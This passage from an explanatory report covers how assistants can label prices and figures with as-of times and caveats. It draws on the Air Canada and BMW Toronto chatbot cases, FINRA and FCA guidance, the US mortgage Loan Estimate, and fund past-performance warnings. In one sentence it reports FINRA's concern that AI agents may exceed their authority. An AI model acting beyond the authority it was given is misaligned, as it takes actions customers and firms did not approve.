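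Zheng and colleagues also found that when models had to write down which version of a record they had read, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong one in 43.7% of its proposals. This is a reason not to rely on the model for a figure's as-of time. The software that fetches the figure can record the time and pass it on unchanged.

When the user will act much later, an extra check now adds little, and the agent should give the as-of time with a sense of how long the figure tends to last. For example:

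> The fare was $352 at 9:00 this morning. Fares on this route change about every two days, so there is roughly a 40% chance that it will be different by this time tomorrow. It's worth checking again before you pay.

The agent should include the 40% only if it has a record of past fares to base it on. Without one, the time and the advice to check again are still useful.

Watching a figure makes sense when the delay is long and the user could still act on a change. The agent has to schedule a task to run after the conversation ends, and agents don't do this reliably. In *Words to World* (2026), the best combination of model and software, Claude Code with Opus 5, met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks. Another agent program, Hermes, sometimes failed to create the required future task. An assistant should therefore offer to watch a fare only if it can schedule the checks, and should confirm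 that they are scheduled before telling the user it is watching. It should also say that an alert may arrive after the fare has gone up. The user could then choose another flight, but only a firm quote or a purchase would have kept the old price.

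## Chatbot offers that the seller refused to honour

A firm quote protects a customer only if the seller accepts that it gave one. When the seller's own chatbot states the figure, the two sides can disagree about that, as two Canadian customers discovered. An airline refused to pay a refund that its chatbot had described, and a car dealer withdrew an offer that its chatbot had made. (All amounts in both cases are in Canadian dollars.)

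### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", using a refund form. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes this reply from Moffatt's screenshot.

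This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned when to apply for it. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home. He applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, and the airline refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the correct page.

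Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

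The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent in making it, that they had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this had cost them money. The airline owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling them a service. It was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

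The award was $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. The tribunal's line items give a difference of $670.88, but it made two $10 addition mistakes, both of which reduced the damages.

### Why the link did not protect the airline

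The chatbot left out the condition that customers had to apply before they finished travelling. Instead, it gave a false condition that looked like a good, specific caveat, with a deadline and the name of a form. An as-of time would not have helped, since nothing in the decision suggests that the policy had recently changed.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. But the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. Moffatt also had little reason to click the link in the chatbot's answer. The answer seemed complete, and the link's label, "bereavement fares", didn't suggest that the linked page contradicted what the chatbot had said.

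The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, published guidance on links in 2021. A firm may use a link to add information to a message that is already fair and balanced, but not to correct one that is false or misleading on its face. Where practicable, the link or the text introducing it should also tell readers what they will find there. The guidance doesn't apply to airlines, but Air Canada's link would have met neither requirement.

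A correct caveat would probably have prevented the dispute:

> Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in your immediate family. You must ask for one before you complete your trip, because the airline does not refund the difference afterwards.

Moffatt could then have asked for the reduced fare first, or stayed at home. Even this wording leaves open whether the airline's real policy covered the flight home, which was on a separate ticket. Moffatt applied the day before that flight, so travel on that ticket was not complete. The tribunal didn't discuss whether the policy covered it.

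It is harder to say what difference a general disclaimer would have made, and the tribunal didn't have to decide. If the chatbot had carried a warning that its answers might be inaccurate, the airline could have argued that relying on them was unreasonable. But a customer who takes such a warning seriously has to check every answer against the rest of the website, and the tribunal saw no reason to expect that of Moffatt.

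### A loan balance offered as a price

In June 2026, Zack Giacomelli was trying to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto. After he enquired online, he began texting with "Quinn", who he assumed was an employee. Quinn offered $27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, which relies on reporting by CBC News. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, which uses the same reporting, adds that Giacomelli asked for $28,000 and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable". Quinn then suggested that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30".

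Moments later, a sales consultant phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot and that the offer was not valid. The dealer valued the car at about $20,000. Its sales manager later explained that the chatbot had wrongly used the loan balance as the amount the dealer should pay. After CBC contacted the dealer, it reinstated the offer of $27,162.79, about 36% more than its own valuation, and Giacomelli accepted.

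The chatbot's offer left out the condition that somebody at the dealer had to value the car and approve the price. Trade-in figures often depend on an inspection as well. In *When a Car Dealership Chatbot Makes Promises the Seller Won't Keep* (2026), Kern passes on advice from a co-founder of CarEdge to ask whether a figure is subject to inspection, how long it is valid and who approved it. CarEdge sells a competing AI tool for car buyers, but the questions are sensible.

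Adding "subject to inspection and approval" would have made the quote indicative, and Giacomelli would have had less reason to count on it. It would not have made the number any better. He might still have driven to the dealer expecting a small adjustment, and lost $7,000 when he got there. A link to the dealer's terms would have had the same weakness as Air Canada's link, because "lock in" suggests a firm price. A better message would have identified the number:

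> Your loan balance is $27,162.79. We have not valued your car yet. A member of our sales team needs to inspect it and approve a price before we can make you an offer.

BMW Toronto says that it will now tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and that only human employees will present buy-back offers. The second change matters more, because a customer who knows that Quinn is a chatbot still can't tell whether anyone has approved the price.

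### Would the Air Canada ruling have helped Giacomelli?

The Autopian argues that the law seemed to be on Giacomelli's side because of the Air Canada case, and the case does make it hard for the dealer to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own offer. But Moffatt won because they had spent money relying on a wrong answer, while Giacomelli learned of the mistake almost at once and still had his car. The Civil Resolution Tribunal described its task as putting Moffatt where they would have been without the false statement. A court that did the same for Giacomelli might have awarded him very little.

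To get the full price, he would probably have needed to show that he had a contract, which could have been difficult. In common-law systems such as Ontario's, a counter-offer normally ends the original offer, so by asking for $28,000 he may have given up the offer of $27,162.79. "Sounds reasonable" may not have been a clear enough acceptance of the higher figure. Courts can also refuse to enforce a bargain if one side knew, or should have known, that the other had made a mistake about the price. No court ruled on these questions because the dealer gave in.

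### Who answers for a company's own chatbot

The Air Canada ruling is good evidence that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot, but it is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show it regularly tested its chatbot's answers against its policies might have a better defence. Neither case settles when a chatbot's offer becomes a binding contract.

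Financial firms also answer to regulators, who can act against a misleading figure even if no customer has sued. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It refers firms to two answers that FINRA published in May 2024, one of which states that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system produces them. Those communications must generally be fair and balanced, and may not contain false, misleading, promissory or exaggerated claims. A brokerage whose chatbot offered a client a price by mistake could therefore face action from FINRA even if the client lost nothing.

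FINRA's other answer deals with supervision. A chatbot's messages may count as correspondence or as retail communications, depending on who receives them and how many people do. A qualified manager generally has to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, while a firm doesn't have to review all correspondence in advance. A chatbot writes a new answer for each customer, so nobody can approve the exact words beforehand, yet thousands of customers may receive nearly the same answer. FINRA doesn't explain how to classify such answers.

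FINRA's *Communications with the Public*, part of the same annual review, lists practices it considers effective. Firms should supervise and keep records of chatbot conversations. Firms with mobile apps should have procedures for checking the data that customers see, which would presumably include the age of a price. FINRA gives less guidance on agents that act for customers. In its annual report, it warns that they may exceed their authority and that their steps may be hard to trace, but it mostly suggests questions for firms to consider. In January 2026 it was still asking firms how they were using agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

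Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on its existing rules. In 2025, some respondents asked the regulator for defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reports that the FCA replied that it could already handle the risks. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) holds individual managers accountable. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for practical guidance on how these rules apply to AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*.

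The FCA has since published two documents. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples add no new requirements, and the FCA considers firms still responsible for AI services they buy from others, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. One expectation is that firms communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

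According to *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, the FCA does not accept a lack of explainability as an excuse for a breach. An insurer would still be accountable for a premium its chatbot quoted, even if nobody could reconstruct how the chatbot reached it.

### Who answers when an assistant reports someone else's price

Responsibility is least clear when a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude reports another company's price. The reasoning in the Air Canada case doesn't carry over easily, because the assistant isn't part of the seller's website and the seller may never have stated the figure. A user who relies on a wrong price might have a claim against the company that makes the assistant, but this could depend on the terms of service, any warnings and whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

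Britain's FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, although tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (19 October 2026), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. According to EconoTimes, she set no deadline.

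Many people don't know what protection they have when they use AI for financial advice. In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 people who use retail financial services, only 40% correctly identified that they would have no formal route to recourse if a general-purpose AI tool advised them on investment options. In a smaller survey of people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

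The line between what the FCA regulates and what it doesn't may move. The first recommendation of the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". According to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, this starts with a study of how general-purpose models outside the perimeter influence people's financial decisions. In its own summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to review the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027.

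If the assistant can also buy things, a mistake may do more harm than a wasted trip. American rules let cardholders dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. But KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* (2026) reports that several large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, warn that customers may have to pay if they authorised an assistant to shop and it misunderstood them. The banks have an interest in saying so, since they might otherwise have to absorb some of the losses.

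Until the law is clearer, an assistant should tell the user whose figure it is reporting and how to get the seller to commit to it. For a used car, it could write:

> The dealer's website listed this car at $31,500 when I checked at 10:15 this morning. The dealer has not confirmed that price to me, and it may not include fees. Before you travel, you could ask a salesperson for the full price in writing and how long it is valid.

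The assistant should also give the user a link to the listing and keep a copy of what it saw. Moffatt had a screenshot to show the tribunal what the chatbot had written, while Air Canada couldn't rely on a tariff it hadn't submitted as evidence. An assistant that gets its figure from a seller's chatbot is in the same position as Giacomelli was with Quinn. It should confirm the price with someone authorised to approve it before telling the user that the offer is firm.

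## The US mortgage Loan Estimate

US mortgage lenders must commit to some figures before they have checked what the borrower told them. Within three business days of receiving an application, a lender must send the borrower a three-page form called the Loan Estimate, and it may not require documents verifying the application before it does so. The form sets out the loan's terms and estimates what the borrower will pay at closing, when the loan becomes final. Regulation Z, a federal rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, limits how far some of those estimates can rise. The Loan Estimate is therefore between an indicative quote and a firm one, because the lender can still turn the borrower down but must pay for some of its underestimates if the loan goes ahead.

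### How the form labels each figure

Kleimann Communication Group, a consultancy, designed and tested the form with the CFPB, and its *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reproduces the final version. The sample, dated 15 February 2013, is for a $211,000 loan from the fictitious Ficus Bank. The loan's interest rate is 4% for the first five years and can then change every three years.

Near the top is a rate-lock box, where the lender ticks "no" or "yes" and, for "yes", adds the date, hour and time zone at which the lock ends. Ficus Bank's lock runs until 5 p.m. on 16 April, 60 days after the date of the form. A note under the box explains that without a lock, the interest rate, points and lender credits can change before closing. (Points are upfront fees that buy a lower rate. Lender credits do the opposite, cutting upfront costs in return for a higher rate.)

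The note gives all other closing costs an earlier expiry of 5 p.m. on 4 March, ten business days after the date of the form. The official sample mistakenly gives this time in Eastern Daylight Time, which didn't start until 10 March that year, so the deadline is ambiguous by an hour.

"Expire" is also slightly misleading, because the costs don't necessarily change on 4 March. That date is the borrower's deadline for telling the lender that they intend to go ahead. The limits on those costs remain in place if the borrower meets the deadline, but otherwise the lender may issue a new, higher estimate.

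Further down, a column headed "Can this amount increase after closing?" gives a yes or no in bold capitals for the main loan terms. Other labels appear beside the figures they apply to.

| Figure | Sample amount | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $211,000 | No increase after closing |
| Interest rate | 4% | Can increase from year 6, to at most 12% in year 15 |
| Monthly principal and interest | $703.33 | Can increase from year 6, to at most $2,068 in year 15 |
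| Property taxes, insurance and assessments | $533 a month | Can increase over time, no maximum given |
| Closing costs | $8,791 | Expiry date, no maximum given |

The column covers only changes after closing, so the "no" beside the loan amount doesn't rule out a change before then. Where the loan contract sets a maximum, the form gives it and the earliest year the borrower could reach it. This is far more useful than "yes" alone, since the monthly payment in the sample could nearly triple. But the borrower can't tell from the form how likely the rate is to reach its 12% maximum.

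Regulation Z also includes rules to keep borrowers from confusing the Loan Estimate with earlier, less reliable quotes. Anyone who gives a borrower a personalised written estimate before the official form must put a warning at the top of the first page, in type of at least 12 points. The warning begins "Your actual rate, payment, and costs could be higher" and tells the borrower to get an official Loan Estimate before choosing a loan. The earlier estimate must not closely resemble the official form. These requirements apply to a "creditor or other person", so it is unclear whether an AI assistant that works out a personal mortgage quote must also give the warning.

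### How far closing costs can rise

Section 1026.19(e)(3) of Regulation Z sets the limits, and the CFPB's *Certain mortgage and variable-rate transactions* (2022) gives that section in full. An estimate counts as made in good faith only if the final charge stays within the limit for its group.

By default, a charge may not rise at all. This rule covers the lender's own fees, fees paid to its affiliates, and services the lender doesn't let the borrower shop for. The limit applies to each charge separately, so a saving on the appraisal can't offset a higher lender fee.

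Some charges may rise by up to 10% in total. These are recording fees, which local governments charge for registering documents, and fees for services that the borrower was free to shop for but bought from a firm on the lender's list. One of these charges can rise by much more than 10% if the others stay the same or fall.

Other charges have no cap. They include property insurance, property taxes, interest for the days between closing and the first full month, deposits into the account from which the lender pays taxes and insurance, and services from a firm the borrower found independently. The lender must still base these estimates on the best information reasonably available, so it can't win business with an insurance figure it knows is too low.

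A lender can replace an estimate with a higher one only for reasons that the rule accepts, which don't include having estimated badly. For example, the lender may discover that the borrower's information was wrong, receive new information, or face an unexpected event such as a flood. A change like this may raise a charge directly, or make the borrower ineligible for the original terms by lowering their credit score or the value of the house. The lender can also revise the estimate if the borrower asks for different terms, locks the rate after receiving the form, or lets the estimate expire. For newly built homes, it can do so when closing is more than 60 days away, if the original form warned of this.

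The lender generally has three business days to send the revised figures after learning of the reason for the change. Until 2018, this deadline could clash with others near the end of the process, so a lender that had already sent the Closing Disclosure, the five-page form with the final figures, sometimes couldn't pass on a cost increase even when it had a valid reason. Lenders called this the "black hole", according to the CFPB's *Federal Mortgage Disclosure Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2018). The 2018 amendment fixed this by letting lenders use the Closing Disclosure to revise an estimate, no matter how soon the closing is.

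If a charge exceeds its limit and the lender has no valid revision, the lender owes the borrower the difference. It can deduct the excess at closing as a lender credit. Otherwise, it has 60 days after closing to refund the excess and send a corrected Closing Disclosure (section 1026.19(f)(2)(v)).

### A worked example

Suppose a borrower receives a Loan Estimate with the invented fees below, and the lender never revises it. The borrower picks a title firm and a pest inspector from the lender's list but finds a surveyor independently.

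| Charge | Limit | Estimate | Final bill | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's fee | No increase | $1,500 | $1,650 | $150 |
| Appraisal, by the lender's appraiser | No increase | $650 | $600 | $0 |
| Title services | 10% in total | $1,300 | $1,520 | |
| Pest inspection | 10% in total | $100 | $90 | |
| Recording fees | 10% in total | $200 | $190 | |
| *Total for the 10% group* | *$1,760* | *$1,600* | *$1,800* | *$40* |
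| Survey | None | $400 | $475 | $0 |
| First year's home insurance | None | $1,400 | $1,750 | $0 |
| Interest to the end of the month | None | $800 | $1,200 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$6,350** | **$7,475** | **$190** |

The lender has to refund the whole $150 increase in its own fee, even though the appraisal cost $50 less than expected. Title services rose by 17%, but the fees in the 10% group were together only $40 over their limit.

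After the refund, the borrower pays $7,285, about 15% ($935) more than the estimate. The lender has fully complied with the rule. Most of the increase comes from charges without a cap, such as the interest, which rose because the loan closed five days earlier in the month than planned. A borrower who had heard only that closing costs "can't rise by more than 10%" would not expect a 15% increase.

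The limit on a charge can also depend on what the borrower does. The lender would owe nothing for the title bill if the borrower had found the title firm independently, but $220 if the firm belonged to the lender. The refund could also disappear if the firm charged more because it found an old debt secured on the house. The 10% group rose by 12.5%, which is over its limit, so the lender could have used that discovery to issue a revised estimate in time.

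### What borrowers understood and misread

Kleimann Communication Group and the CFPB began with small-scale interviews. Kleimann's *Know Before You Owe* (2012) describes ten rounds of them. The team redesigned the forms between rounds, and one of its guiding questions was how to make sure borrowers could see which terms and costs might vary.

In May and June 2013, the team ran a controlled experiment with 858 people in 20 places across the US. About half had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years, and the rest hoped to do so within two. The team gave 428 people the older forms and 430 the new Loan Estimate and Closing Disclosure. Some saw fixed-rate loans and others saw adjustable-rate loans, and about half of each type had complications, such as a balance that could grow over time. Everyone had an hour to compare two loans, answer questions about one of them, and then compare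 its first estimate with its final figures.

People with the new forms answered 76.2% of the 39 scored questions correctly, compared with 59.3% for people with the older forms. This gap slightly overstates the improvement, because ten of the questions were follow-ups, and people who got the first part wrong usually also scored zero on the follow-up. On the 29 questions that everyone had to answer, the scores were 79.3% with the new forms and 64.5% with the older ones.

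The results are more mixed for questions about change.

| Question | Older forms | New forms |
|---|---|---|
| Can the interest rate change? | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| When can it change? (follow-up) | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| What is the highest total monthly payment? (follow-up) | 36.9% | 73.0% |
| What is the highest payment of principal and interest? (final form) | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| Which closing cost changed between the two forms? (follow-up) | 47.0% | 47.9% |

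Nearly everyone could already tell from the older forms whether the rate could change, and the new design helped more with identifying when and by how much. But most of the improvement in identifying the highest total monthly payment came from fixed-rate loans, where the share of correct answers rose from 7.5% to 69.8%. For adjustable loans, where the size of future payments matters most, it rose only from 66.4% to 76.3%. Even with the new forms, more than half of the participants couldn't identify the highest payment of principal and interest.

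The new forms didn't noticeably help people find an individual closing cost that had changed, which is a weakness in a system that depends partly on borrowers noticing increases. Only 46.3% of people with the Loan Estimate gave the right amount for total closing costs, compared with 86.2% of people with the older form. Another 51.6% of those with the Loan Estimate gave the "cash to close", a larger sum that includes the down payment, because the form displayed it more prominently. The CFPB then gave each amount its own row and tested the change on 12 people, which is enough to catch an obvious problem but too few to show how many borrowers still confuse the two.

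The questions didn't cover when the estimated closing costs expire or how far they can rise. Kleimann Communication Group was also testing its own design, and 63% of the sample were college graduates. The test took place in a quiet room with a supervisor, and Kleimann acknowledges that people might do worse amid real distractions. The experiment didn't follow anyone through a real mortgage, so it can't show whether the form leads borrowers to cheaper loans or spares them surprises at closing.

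The redesign also removed a useful way to compare final charges with the estimate. The older estimate had a table that sorted charges into those that couldn't change, those that could rise by up to 10%, and those without a limit. The older closing form compared each group with its estimate. According to the CFPB's guide for small lenders, *TILA-RESPA Integrated Disclosure rule* (2018), the Closing Disclosure has no equivalent chart. It does flag an increase that breaks the limits, but a borrower who wants to check the lender's arithmetic needs to know the limit for each group.

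### Proposals to loosen the rule in 2026

The limits were still in force in summer 2026, but the CFPB was considering changes. In March, an executive order directed it to consider replacing the form's timing rules with a "materiality-based standard", under which the size of a change would matter more than fixed waiting periods. In July, the CFPB published 22 questions for public comment, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the CFPB suggested the deadlines and limits might complicate lending and delay closings. The request for comment didn't change lenders' duties, and comments closed on 10 August.

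Lenders mainly complain that they must commit to detailed figures too early. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues RFI on TRID rule rescission and reverse mortgages* (2026) objects that the limits apply to estimates based on "scant information". A rule that penalises only underestimates also gives lenders a reason to estimate high, although they could then lose customers who compare offers. National Consumer Law Center's *Softening Truth in Lending and Real Estate Settlement Rules is a Roadmap*, however, urges the CFPB to enforce the existing rule rather than weaken it, and notes that the industry has already spent heavily on adopting it.

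The *Home Affordability Through Mortgage Simplification Act*, a draft bill in Congress, would let lenders revise an estimate without showing that circumstances had changed (Fitzgerald, 2026, 23 June version). The revision couldn't raise the interest rate or the lender's origination charges, and it would reset the limits only for the fees it affected. In the worked example, the borrower would probably keep the $150 refund but might lose the $40, because the lender could raise the title estimate without giving one of the reasons now required. An assistant that explains the 10% limit should therefore check that it still applies.

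### What an assistant can copy

An assistant can restore the labels that the redesign removed. If a borrower uploaded the estimate from the worked example, issued on Friday 4 December 2026, it could write:

> Your estimated closing costs are $6,350. The lender's fee and appraisal ($2,150) can't rise unless the lender has a valid reason to revise them, such as a change to your application. Title services, pest inspection and recording ($1,600) can rise to $1,760 in total if you use firms on the lender's list. The other $2,600 has no cap. You can keep these limits if you tell the lender by 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December that you want to go ahead.

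The Loan Estimate labels groups of charges instead of attaching "estimated" to every line, and it gives the deadline together with what the borrower has to do. For reverse mortgages, which use different forms, the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.19* lets a lender cover many uncertain figures with one statement that they are estimates, or label only the items that the missing information mainly affects. Labeling only the affected items is the better model for an assistant.

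The same commentary offers a model for deciding when to send an update. For ordinary loans, a lender must send a correction if the annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses interest and certain fees as a yearly rate, changes by more than an eighth of a percentage point. If the lender first disclosed an APR of 7.00%, it has to send a correction if the rate at closing is 7.15%, but not if it is 7.10%. The borrower must receive the correction at least three business days before closing. An assistant watching a price could agree on a similar threshold and notice period with the user.

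An assistant can't copy the legal duty behind the labels. "This fee can't rise" is credible on a mortgage because the lender has to refund any increase. If an assistant wrote that a plumber's $600 estimate "can rise by up to 10%", it would be guessing. Unless the plumber has agreed to a maximum, the assistant should suggest asking for one in writing. The company behind the assistant could promise to refund any increase above 10% itself, but it would need the money to honour that guarantee.

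## The warning that past performance does not guarantee future results

A mortgage lender can promise that a fee won't rise, because it can cover any increase itself. A company that sells mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and bonds, can't make a similar promise about next year's return. If it advertises a fund's past returns, US rules require it to warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results". Most people seem to understand this warning, but in experiments it has made little or no difference to what they choose.

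A past return, such as a fund's 18% gain in the year to 30 November 2026, is settled rather than volatile, conditional or provisional. But readers infer from it that the fund will also do well next year. That forecast is doubtful, and a useful caveat has to address it.

### What US fund advertisements must include

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these advertisements under Rule 482, which it summarises in a Federal Register notice (2025). An advertisement that shows an ordinary mutual fund's past returns must include returns calculated in a standard way, any sales charges, and a warning, which the rule calls a legend. The company must also publish month-end returns on a website or provide them on a free phone line, and the advertisement must mention this.

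According to the rule's text, as reproduced by the legal library Chan Robles, the legend must disclose that the figures represent past performance, that past performance does not guarantee future results, and that returns and the value of the investment will fluctuate, so investors may get back more or less than they paid. Newall and Parker (2019), in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, note that the SEC doesn't require exact wording, although the SEC itself uses the phrase "past performance does not guarantee future results".

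An investor who sees September's figures in a December advertisement can look up November's month-end figures to check whether the return is up to date. The legend is the investor's only guidance on whether the return will last.

*Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) cites research finding that a fund manager who beats the average one year has a less than even chance of doing so the next. Among funds that take similar risks, fees are a better guide to future returns than past performance, because a fund charges them every year whether it does well or badly. A fund that holds riskier investments should earn more over the long run, though less predictably.

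### Why an advertised return seems to matter

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, showed people advertisements for funds that had beaten their competitors. The advertisements had either no warning, the SEC's warning in more or less prominent form, or a stronger warning. CBS News quotes the researchers as finding that people who saw the SEC's warning were "just as likely to invest in a fund" as people who saw none. Both groups also expected the same returns.

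The stronger warning advised people not to expect the fund's past performance to continue. It added that, according to studies, funds that beat their peers generally don't do so again, and that strong past performance is "often a matter of chance". Mercer and colleagues concluded that a warning like this would be much more effective.

Taha, one of the three researchers, later used linguistics to explain why the usual warning fails. *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* (Taha, 2019) gives the example of a hungry man who asks a shopkeeper about restaurants. If the shopkeeper mentions one ten minutes away, the man will assume it is open, because otherwise the answer would be useless. Investors similarly assume that a company wouldn't advertise a return if it had no bearing on their decision. Taha argues that regulators should often ban advertisers from highlighting a feature that people wrongly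 believe is important, instead of requiring a disclaimer. Taha and Palmiter already leaned towards banning performance advertisements when the 2010 study came out, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*.

### People understand the warning and still follow the trend

*Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments on how people interpret the warning. In the first, 167 people recruited online imagined investing $1,000 in one of two invented funds, Mobar and Tunip. The funds had the same average return, but one fund's returns rose steadily while the other's followed no pattern. Participants saw 4, 7 or 11 quarters of returns, and about half also saw the SEC's warning.

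People preferred the rising fund more strongly when the streak was longer. On a nine-point scale, with 5 as the midpoint, their preference averaged 5.60 after 4 quarters and 7.04 after 11. The warning made no detectable difference, although 81% of the people who had seen it recognised it afterwards.

Johnson and colleagues then asked participants what the warning meant. Agreement that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" averaged 7.02 out of 9, while agreement that it is "completely irrelevant" averaged 4.29. This is a natural reading, since a weather forecaster who can't guarantee rain may still have good reason to expect it. People also agreed with the warning (7.53 out of 9) whether or not their advertisement had included it, so most of them already knew it.

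The researchers attribute the preference for long streaks to the "hot hand" bias, the belief that a streak in a random process will continue. They wrote a warning that contradicts this belief. It stated that, according to scientific research, "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck", so their past performance is irrelevant.

| Participants | Measure | SEC's warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
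| 120 people online | Likelihood of buying the fund (1–9) | 6.59 | 5.68 |
| 70 people online | Preference for a fund with 8 quarters of gains over one with 4 (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.23 |
| The same 70 people | Share of $1,000 put into the fund with 8 quarters | $604 | $541 |
| 86 university staff | Likelihood of buying the fund (1–9) | 5.23 | 4.29 |

The stronger warning lowered the average on the three rating scales by about half a standard deviation, but the difference in dollars could be due to chance. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement didn't help. In the experiment with 120 people, 48% recognised the SEC's wording when it was at the top and 71% when it was at the bottom.

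These results are weaker evidence that the stronger warning reduces trend-following than they first appear. Only the experiment with 70 people directly showed that the warning reduced the preference for a longer streak. Among the university staff, the warning made the fund less attractive however long the streak was, so it may simply have put people off mutual funds. A supplementary experiment suggested that the warning works less well when people see a longer history. The investments were also imaginary, so participants lost no money if they chose badly.

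### Sixty choices with real money

Weiss-Cohen and colleagues paid people according to their choices, with an average bonus of $4.30. In three experiments whose plans were published in advance, 1,600 Americans chose 60 times between a cheap fund and an expensive one, with each choice standing for a month. Both funds earned the actual monthly return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, adjusted up or down by a random amount, less fees. After every choice, participants saw how both funds had done.

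Some participants saw a neutral message and others saw the SEC's warning. In two of the experiments, a third group saw a message that Newall and Parker devised. It said that some people go by past performance, but that "funds with low fees have the highest future results". The table shows the share of choices that went to the cheap fund.

| Participants and funds | Annual fees | No warning | SEC's warning | Low-fee message |
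|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people who had owned shares, index funds | 0.1% or 0.7% | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| 600 people who had owned shares, actively managed funds | 0.5% or 1.5% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| 600 people who had never owned shares, index funds | 0.1% or 0.7% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The SEC's warning produced no statistically significant differences compared with no warning. The low-fee message raised the share by 12 percentage points among experienced investors and by more than 23 among newcomers.

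The SEC's warning weakened people's reaction to the previous month's results in both experiments with index funds, but strengthened it in the one with actively managed funds. It also seemed to push people who knew little about finance towards the expensive fund. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues suggest that these people took a high fee as a sign of quality because they had been warned not to rely on past returns and given no other guidance.

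It isn't clear who was most at risk of this harm. The paper's discussion identifies experienced investors with low financial literacy, but the researchers' shorter summary, *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance*, identifies people with low literacy and no previous investments. This inconsistency makes the harm less certain than the lack of benefit.

Many participants appeared to stay with a fund if it had just won and switch if it had just lost. Of the four patterns the researchers compared, this one best described 46% of participants, while always choosing the cheap fund best described 23%.

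They were unlikely to learn otherwise from feedback. In the index-fund experiments, the fee gap was worth 0.05 percentage points a month, while the random part of each fund's return had a standard deviation of 2 points. After all 60 months, the cheap fund had about a 55% chance of being ahead. It would have needed more than 700 years to reach a 95% chance. The researchers had chosen more random variation than most index funds have, but real investors also see far too few months of returns to discover the value of low fees that way.

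### Correct the belief or suggest an alternative?

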